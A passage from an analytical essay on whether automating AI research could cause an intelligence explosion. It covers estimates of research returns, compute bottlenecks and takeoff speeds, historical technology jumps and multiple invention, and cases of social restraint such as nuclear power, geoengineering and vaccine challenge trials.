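Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but researchers can estimate $r$ from historical data if efficiency has grown at a steady rate. Growth in research input must then have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used evidence of this kind to argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that report with later work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and with two studies from the research organisation Epoch AI, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and the other by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

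| Researchers | Evidence | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Progress in several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
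| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. The margin is narrow in Tadepalli's figure, where efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, the highest of which is more than ten times the lowest.

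Tadepalli also objects to describing research with a single $r$. In the standard model, a large enough crowd of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs adequate returns on both. People become the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do if capability lags, while lagging efficiency means that a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

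The central estimate for the returns on capability, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45. This is well above the threshold of 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were only meant to span the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the combinations.

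In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count experiments as well as staff and also put the return to research at about 1. They then ask how much a better model currently speeds up work on the next one, measuring models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

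Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also think the benefit per point is rising, so the gap could close soon.

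All these figures come from a period when people did most of the research and both staff and chips multiplied every year. That period may already be ending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input is now rising that much faster, the old ratio of growth rates is a poor guide to the new one. Ord adds that results near the threshold are extremely sensitive to small differences, and that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether an explosion will follow.

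### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The simple version of the model assumes that research requires only thinking. Real AI research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If better thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips, and progress would slow even if $r$ were above 1.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far firms switch between labour and computing when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, researchers' thinking can replace computing-heavy experiments well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits what any number of researchers can do, and an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as research advances. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could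 have set off an explosion by themselves, which is hard to believe.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these changes imply an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

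The second calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As a company's largest models grow, a test at nearly full size gets more expensive, even while chips get cheaper. The elasticity is then about zero, so extra thinking cannot make up for missing experiments at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so Whitfill and Wu accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development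 computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

A fixed supply of chips could also hold back progress in software. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in software helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, those improvements might stop once companies stopped adding chips. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed supply, they would look for different methods and might find them. An estimate of $r$ partly reflects what people chose to pay for, as did the accuracy of the missiles MacKenzie studied.

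### Christiano's continuous takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that somebody will build slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. The worse version would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as AGI. By the time AGI arrived, the world would already be changing very quickly, and no small group could leap ahead while everyone else was still living in an ordinary world.

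Christiano turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growing at about 19 per cent a year, several times the recent rate. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

People often call this view "slow takeoff", but the progress it describes would be slow only compared with the minutes or days in Bostrom's scenario. Astral Codex Ten compares it to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. The comparison introduces a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another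 year.

Christiano's argument is persuasive about what engineers can build, since most technologies arrive in a cruder version first. It is less persuasive about what the rest of the world would see, because his forecast of the pace of AI depends on assumptions about adoption and secrecy. The cruder versions raise world output only if people use them. A company could keep its best systems for its own research, while hospitals and builders took years to adopt the ones on sale. AGI would then seem sudden to everyone outside the laboratory, even if progress inside it had been smooth.

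Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect such a gap. They distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones useful across the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of programming and mathematics. They therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Economic statistics would be a poor warning of a narrow acceleration.

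### The social choices behind the numbers

The models include at least four things that people control: investment, access to chips, permission to do research, and secrecy. Modellers often hold these constant, an assumption that gets harder to defend the further ahead they forecast. The accelerating example above lasts nearly three years, which is long enough for governments to change and investors to lose patience.

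The condition $r > 1$ assumes a fixed number of chips. Modellers chose this as a demanding test, since progress that accelerates on fixed hardware would presumably be faster with more. The assumption is also fairly realistic over a few months, because chip factories take years to build. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops it and lets a richer economy pay for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

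A richer economy buys more chips only if somebody decides to spend the money on them. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their version that computing power and data accumulate one for one with output. They also observe that AI companies currently pay for most of their expansion with outside investment, not revenue. For now, this part of the feedback loop depends on what investors believe about the future of AI, and a loss of confidence could weaken it while the technology was still improving.

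Holding hardware constant is a cautious assumption only if hardware would otherwise increase, and people can stop chips from being installed. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They think such barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible.

**Access to chips.** If a government halves the computing power available for research in the accelerating example, every doubling takes about 1.5 times as long, and ten take about 1,580 days instead of 1,040. But each doubling is still shorter than the last by the same proportion, because $C$ does not affect $r$. Unlike a compulsory wait, a single cut therefore delays the process without limiting how fast it can become. If experiments are a real bottleneck, the cut would have a larger effect than it does in this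 simple model.

Managers also decide how to divide the chips they have. Tadepalli assumes that a company allocates its staff and computing power to get as much research done as possible. A company that also has to serve customers or run safety tests will do less research than that, so the assumption gives an upper limit on progress with the available chips. OpenAI's hundredfold shift in six months shows how quickly a company can change its priorities.

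None of the equations has a term for permission to carry out research. In the models, a laboratory starts its next experiment as soon as it has the people and the chips. Ord lists several rules that would change this, including limits on how much AI's abilities can grow each month, compulsory pauses when they reach certain levels, and a requirement to keep people in meaningful control.

Tadepalli's formulas give a rough idea of what a law reserving research tasks for people might achieve. Suppose the law reserves a tenth of tasks, weighted by the time they take. Research output could then never exceed a fixed multiple of what the human staff could produce alone. That multiple is ten if every task is indispensable, and about 370 at Tadepalli's central estimate of how well tasks can replace one another. In this model, the law would rule out a runaway explosion but might allow an enormous acceleration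 first. The models normally treat the share of tasks that people do as a fact about what AI is capable of, but it also depends on what AI is allowed to do.

Tadepalli proposes a cap on efficiency instead, which would hold $r$ at or below 1. This would mean reducing the returns on efficiency by about 6 per cent at the central estimate and by 60 per cent at the top of the range, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A regulator would also find efficiency hard to police, since an improvement may consist of a few lines of code that never leave the company.

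**Secrecy.** Most of the models treat software efficiency as one shared stock of knowledge. But rival companies that hide their results have to make the same discoveries separately, and this duplication reduces $\lambda$. More openness would reduce the duplication and could speed up progress for everyone, including the companies that were behind. So $\lambda$ depends partly on publishing habits and trade secrets, and there is no strong reason to expect it to stay the same once AI does the research.

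Secrecy also explains why the estimates are so poor. The companies closest to a takeoff hold most of the evidence about whether one has started. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI for their own research, and little on the training of recent models. They list figures companies could publish without much harm, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Ord proposes that governments require companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes.

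The number of people who could change the course of a takeoff depends on which feedback loop drives it. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also sped up chip design and manufacturing would probably start more gradually and involve many industries and countries. Suppliers in any of them could then slow it down by refusing to sell. In a software explosion, the decision to slow down might belong to the managers of one laboratory and the government with authority over them.

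## How often technology has jumped, and how often inventions recur

The equations behind a fast takeoff depend on quantities that nobody can yet measure well, but we can make a cruder check from history without them. Some researchers have counted how often technologies leapt far ahead of their past trends, which helps us judge whether AI might do the same. To help judge whether anyone could have prevented an invention, others have counted how often separate people made the same one.

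### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of a jump is the number of years by which progress came early:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

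Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 represents a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Catching up with the earlier trend doesn't count as a jump, so if progress stops for a century and then returns to the trend all at once, the jump is zero.

AI Impacts (2019) calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. Because a patchy record can easily produce surprises, it also had a researcher judge whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and called those that did "robust".

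*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends. Ten events caused large robust jumps, among them the first Egyptian pyramid, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a new kind of superconductor. Five more caused moderate robust jumps. Another 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier record was too unclear for Grace to find them remarkable. Most progress was gradual, with large robust jumps supplying on average about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

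About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as only a loose upper bound on the chance that a typical technology jumps, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for images of abrupt graphs.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps looked big to him, and he guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. The figure is rough, since he mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. For AI he raised the estimate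 to about 30 per cent, again by judgement. He also noted that such figures might apply only while people do the research.

AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in two trends within AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems. The second trend included AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning, but which was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. A technology can evidently change direction without a large break in its measured performance.

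For a takeoff, a lasting change in the rate of progress matters more than a single jump. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material raised it past 90 kelvin. After that it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

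### Why three trends jumped

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Physics explains most of the size of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons. Nuclear fission releases vastly more energy than a chemical reaction, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so engineers could not get there by gradually improving existing explosives. But politics strongly influenced the timing. Physicists discovered fission only in late 1938, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices on the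 Manhattan Project. Without the war, the jump would probably have come later and been about as large.

Whether a technology appears to have jumped also depends on the measure. Early nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than conventional ones, so a historian who tracked cost might have found no jump.

The intercontinental missile was a jump that somebody could have predicted. The Soviet Union first successfully tested one in August 1957. Early versions flew at about 11,000 miles per hour and could get from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, a trip that took aircraft many hours. AI Impacts counts this as about 500 years of progress in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic.

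Rockets had been improving gradually. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Rocket speeds did not count towards the record until a rocket could fly that far, so years of improvement then entered the record all at once. Anyone following rockets could have seen the jump coming, even though aircraft speeds gave no sign of it.

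AI research may have a similar threshold. If a laboratory needs human researchers until its AI can complete whole projects alone, years of steady improvement might speed up research only a little before the AI gains the last ability it lacks.

The third case, the *Great Eastern*, needed no new science. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this steamship of the 1850s to be about five times as heavy as any ship before it, essentially because he thought it would be a good idea, according to Grace. He meant it for voyages to the Far East, but too few passengers wanted to go. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it in 1864 after years of losses. It then laid telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

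The *Great Eastern* also gives a reason to be cautious about the curves that takeoff theorists use. If ships had been growing exponentially, Brunel's was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, Brunel's ship was only 11 to 13 years early, and ships would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Ord expects something outside the model to stop AI before it reaches infinity. For the *Great Eastern*, the obstacles included a shortage of customers and the lack of a dry dock big enough to repair it.

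### Money, prestige and delay

Social decisions can cause jumps in technology as well as slow it down. Brunel's ambition caused one jump, and the American government's fear of a German bomb caused another. In the First World War the German army built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and fired a small payload, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun some time before anybody thought it worthwhile.

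Social decisions can delay a jump too. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after about a month. The next working cable came eight years later, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money and founding companies when others had lost interest, and may have brought the working cable forward by years. Neither the delay nor Field's persistence changed the size of the jump much, since the alternative was still a ship that took more than a week.

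Jumps were most common in product features that were not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. One possible reason, which Grace raises but does not test, is that when many firms compete to improve a measure, they leave fewer large gains for a newcomer to find. If this is right, AI should improve fairly smoothly on the abilities that companies compete over, and less predictably on those that few people are trying to improve.

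A jump caused by money also requires spending to start low. AI companies already spend so much that a sudden hundredfold rise in the total is hard to imagine. But a jump could come within a company from an abrupt shift, like OpenAI's shift towards using AI for internal coding.

### Whether somebody else would have invented it

The world might have waited decades for a ship as large as Brunel's if he had become a lawyer, but people would have had electric light even without Thomas Edison, because Joseph Swan patented an incandescent bulb in the same year. Sociologists have long collected such coincidences. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) took them to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. Two years earlier, in a passage quoted in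 *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation.

Merton thought great scientists still mattered, because a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, losing a genius slows science more than it changes its direction.

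Merton pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders paid for only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Whether a discovery is inevitable therefore depends partly on how a society pays for research.

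*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure how often people independently make the same discovery, which a list of coincidences can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of protein structures found a similar rate, 2.9 per cent. Clancy calculates a rate of only about 0.02 per cent for American patents, based on official disputes over who invented something first.

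These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if an inventor gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is $p$ each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

With $p$ at 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. But ideas that look important attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If $p$ rises to 10 per cent, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries in human knowledge are fairly secure, but the smaller ones that branch off from them are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody recognises beforehand.

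Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, at least one other person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. In 72 of those, more than one person succeeded or came close. The rate of multiple invention did not change much over the period. These findings support Clancy's view that important ideas have more backup, although Potter could not always tell whether inventors had worked independently. Potter's result is weaker than Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies have two or more nearly simultaneous inventors, since Potter found no second effort for about 85 of the inventions.

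Even a very high rate of simultaneous invention would not refute the social shaping of technology. Edison and Swan could read the same science and hoped to sell to similar customers, and Merton himself included social needs among the things that draw researchers to a problem. Simultaneous invention shows that a particular inventor was replaceable, but it doesn't show that a different society would have produced the same invention. To test that, researchers need to compare societies that had little contact with each other.

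War has sometimes partly separated scientific communities. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year, and scientists on the two sides drifted towards different subjects while it lasted. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions. In both cases, the two sides had shared a scientific tradition before the separation.

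### Societies that took other paths

Premodern societies were more isolated than modern ones. Pacific islanders navigated with the help of charts made from sticks, and the people of Cahokia, in North America, built a large hierarchical society without writing. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks such cases should count as evidence about which technologies were possible. In *No True Scotland*, he considers five reasons for excluding them and rejects each.

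One objection is that these were not real civilisations. But if we define a real civilisation as one with writing, roads and stone monuments, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations develop them. Another objection is that real civilisations leave great works behind. This favours societies that built in stone, and historical trends are only as reliable as the records that survive. In the second century, the Kushan Empire put up a wooden tower near modern Peshawar that was reportedly between 400 and 700 feet tall, and it eventually burned down after lightning strikes. At the upper end of that range, it would have been taller than the Great Pyramid, which AI Impacts treats as the height record until 1311.

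Maas also rejects ranking societies by how well they treated their people, because oppressive states had technology too, or by how long they lasted, because "barbarian" neighbours sometimes outlived empires.

The most serious objection is that only the technologies that led to the Industrial Revolution matter. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts on technology like a force field, making technology's path more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier technologies were essential depends on whether the main cause was coal, the printing press or a culture of improvement.

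The reply is a good argument against excluding premodern cases altogether, but Heilbroner's point still affects how much weight they deserve in a debate about AI. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, buy similar chips and watch each other's results, so they are much less likely to diverge than two societies that had never met. Dafoe's view that competition narrows choices over long periods supports the same conclusion. Maas also wants to count cases of convergence, and some of these are important, such as the three or four independent inventions of writing.

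Technologies are not always invented soon after their prerequisites exist, either. Asterisk describes a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and blown glass about 2,000, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, so apparently nobody combined the two ideas for more than a thousand years.

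### Pace, direction and control

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, argues that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually in some form. This leaves more room for choice than it may seem to, because a detail in the history of technology, such as whether people can inspect an AI system's reasoning, might still determine whether the system is safe. The order of inventions also matters for safety, as Dafoe's example of the seat belt suggests.

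The historical record makes a sudden leap in AI plausible, but does not show that one is likely. It is a weaker guide to how much warning people would have. Physicists had known about fission for more than six years by August 1945, but most of the public learned of the atomic bomb only after the United States had used it. The steamships that Perry took to Japan in 1853 came from decades of gradual improvement, but the slow pace did not help the Japanese government, which had not followed these developments.

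The size of a jump is also a poor guide to who can control the result. Nuclear explosives made one of the largest jumps on AI Impacts' list, yet only a few governments could build them at first, so later efforts to limit them had a chance of working. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew smoothly, and so many people now depend on them that switching them off would be extremely difficult.

Repeated invention bears more directly on control. When several teams are close to the same result, one team that holds back only delays it until another finishes, so stopping it requires an agreement among all of them. Merton's condition suggests that such an agreement is most likely to succeed when few teams can do the work. By that standard, governments could restrict large training runs much more easily than better algorithms, because only a few companies can afford large runs, while even a student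 might think of a better algorithm.

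## Technologies that social constraint held back

People have sometimes practiced restraint, which here means deciding to delay, limit or give up a technology that some actor had reason to pursue. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected large gains from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have directly affected them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, studied nuclear power, solar geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts picked cases that looked promising, so these cases are better evidence of how restraint works than of how common it is.

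### Nuclear power

Governments and power companies had good reasons to want nuclear power. It can run day and night, needs little fuel, and emits almost no air pollution or carbon dioxide. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) cites a 1970s forecast that the world would have 913 to 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The world had 383 gigawatts in 2015.

In the United States, local protests stopped a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and campaigners later founded national organisations. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), the campaigners never defeated nuclear power directly in national politics. Instead, the federal regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those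 begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger could not tell whether anybody had intended this.

Elsewhere the decision was openly political. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and rejected it again in 2011, with 94 per cent against, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima also led the German government to phase out its reactors, the last of which closed in 2023. In France, by contrast, the government announced a large building programme after the oil crisis of 1973 without a parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity.

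To estimate what Americans gave up, Heninger imagines nuclear power replacing other sources for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, replacing coal would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths. How much Americans gave up therefore depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power would have replaced. The German figures are more reliable because the plants already existed. Each year, closing half of them added about $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths. The reductions in nuclear waste and accident risk were worth $0.2 billion a year.

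The cost of building reactors originally fell. Engineers often describe such a fall with a learning curve:

$$C = aX^{b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1-2^{b}$$

Here $C$ is the cost per kilowatt, $X$ is the total capacity built worldwide so far, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ is −0.4, each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by 24 per cent, which is the average learning rate Lang finds for the early reactors. In the late 1960s the American learning rate went from 23 per cent to −94 per cent, so costs nearly doubled with each doubling of world capacity. Costs also turned upwards in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and India, but not in South Korea, which started later.

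Lang does not investigate the causes, but thinks they probably stem from public fear of nuclear power and the political response to it. The early fall in costs may be misleading. Lang reanalysed data on 349 reactors from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering and colleagues. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the earliest reactors in the data were small demonstration plants, followed by plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price. Neither group is a good guide to the cost of the much larger reactors that came later. Koomey and colleagues also point out that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the country's worst nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

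Engineers have since tried to estimate how much of the rise safety rules caused. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor. They attribute about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interrupting work on site. Another 30 per cent came from design changes, some also made for safety. Most of the rest came from falling performance on building sites, where one survey found workers idle for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials. The containment building's direct cost is only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant.

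China's experience suggests that strict oversight need not make nuclear power uneconomic. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, report that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. They credit stable rules, cheap state finance and a deliberate effort to make components domestically. American utilities, by contrast, had built some 20 different reactors at once, Lovering told Axios. Society did hold back nuclear power in the United States, but part of the constraint was bad organisation that nobody had chosen as a safety measure.

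After decades, some of this restraint may now be ending. In September 2026 the Italian Senate approved a legal framework for new reactors, although ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that the law does not authorise anyone to build one. Support was strongest among Italians too young to remember Chernobyl. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that the Swiss parliament voted in June to allow new plants, and the question is heading for a referendum. In the United States, technology companies that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of a nuclear revival, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

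### Solar geoengineering

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by sending some sunlight back to space. In its case study of this idea, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

No single actor could collect trillions of dollars, though. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, and that an oil company trying to protect its market would barely break even. A government would need little restraint to turn down $10 billion to avoid a quarrel with its neighbours. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance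 to temptation.

Opponents held back geoengineering at the research stage. Before 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on it, because many of them thought the subject improper. A climate scientist told O'Callaghan (2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*) that people saw it as a way to discourage cuts in emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an article that took the idea seriously. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Crutzen's prestige probably mattered, but many scientists were losing patience with slow progress on emissions at the time, so some of the increase might have come without him.

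Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Harvard researchers planned to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon, and in 2021 they wanted to test the equipment in northern Sweden. Environmental groups objected, as did the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region. The researchers called off the flight and later abandoned the project. Korzekwa describes a circular problem in which opponents say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments.

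AI Impacts' estimate of trillions in benefits assumes that sunlight reflection would work acceptably well. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. If it could not, the world will have given up much less than estimated.

The taboo has weakened considerably since Heninger's study. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Dafoe would expect this kind of pressure to weaken restraint. Opponents now also seek state and federal bans on the research, which the Federation of American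 Scientists argues against in *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*.

### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for some participants to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, which gives an answer sooner and with fewer people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British researchers infected their first volunteers only in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

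Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.8 million years of life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the total loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The vaccine makers would have gained very little of this value. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing two months earlier.

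Korzekwa explains the delay by the incentives of ethics boards, which American law has required for much medical research since 1974. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it if thousands of strangers die because a vaccine came late. With these incentives, board members don't have to be especially brave or far-sighted to block something of enormous value. Korzekwa suggests considering similar boards for AI. The constraint on challenge trials is only partial, however. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2 per cent of trials in infectious disease.

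### Cloning and inherited gene editing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. A few fertility doctors and a religious sect soon said they would clone a person. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, and in 1998 European governments began signing a treaty against it. The sect claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence.

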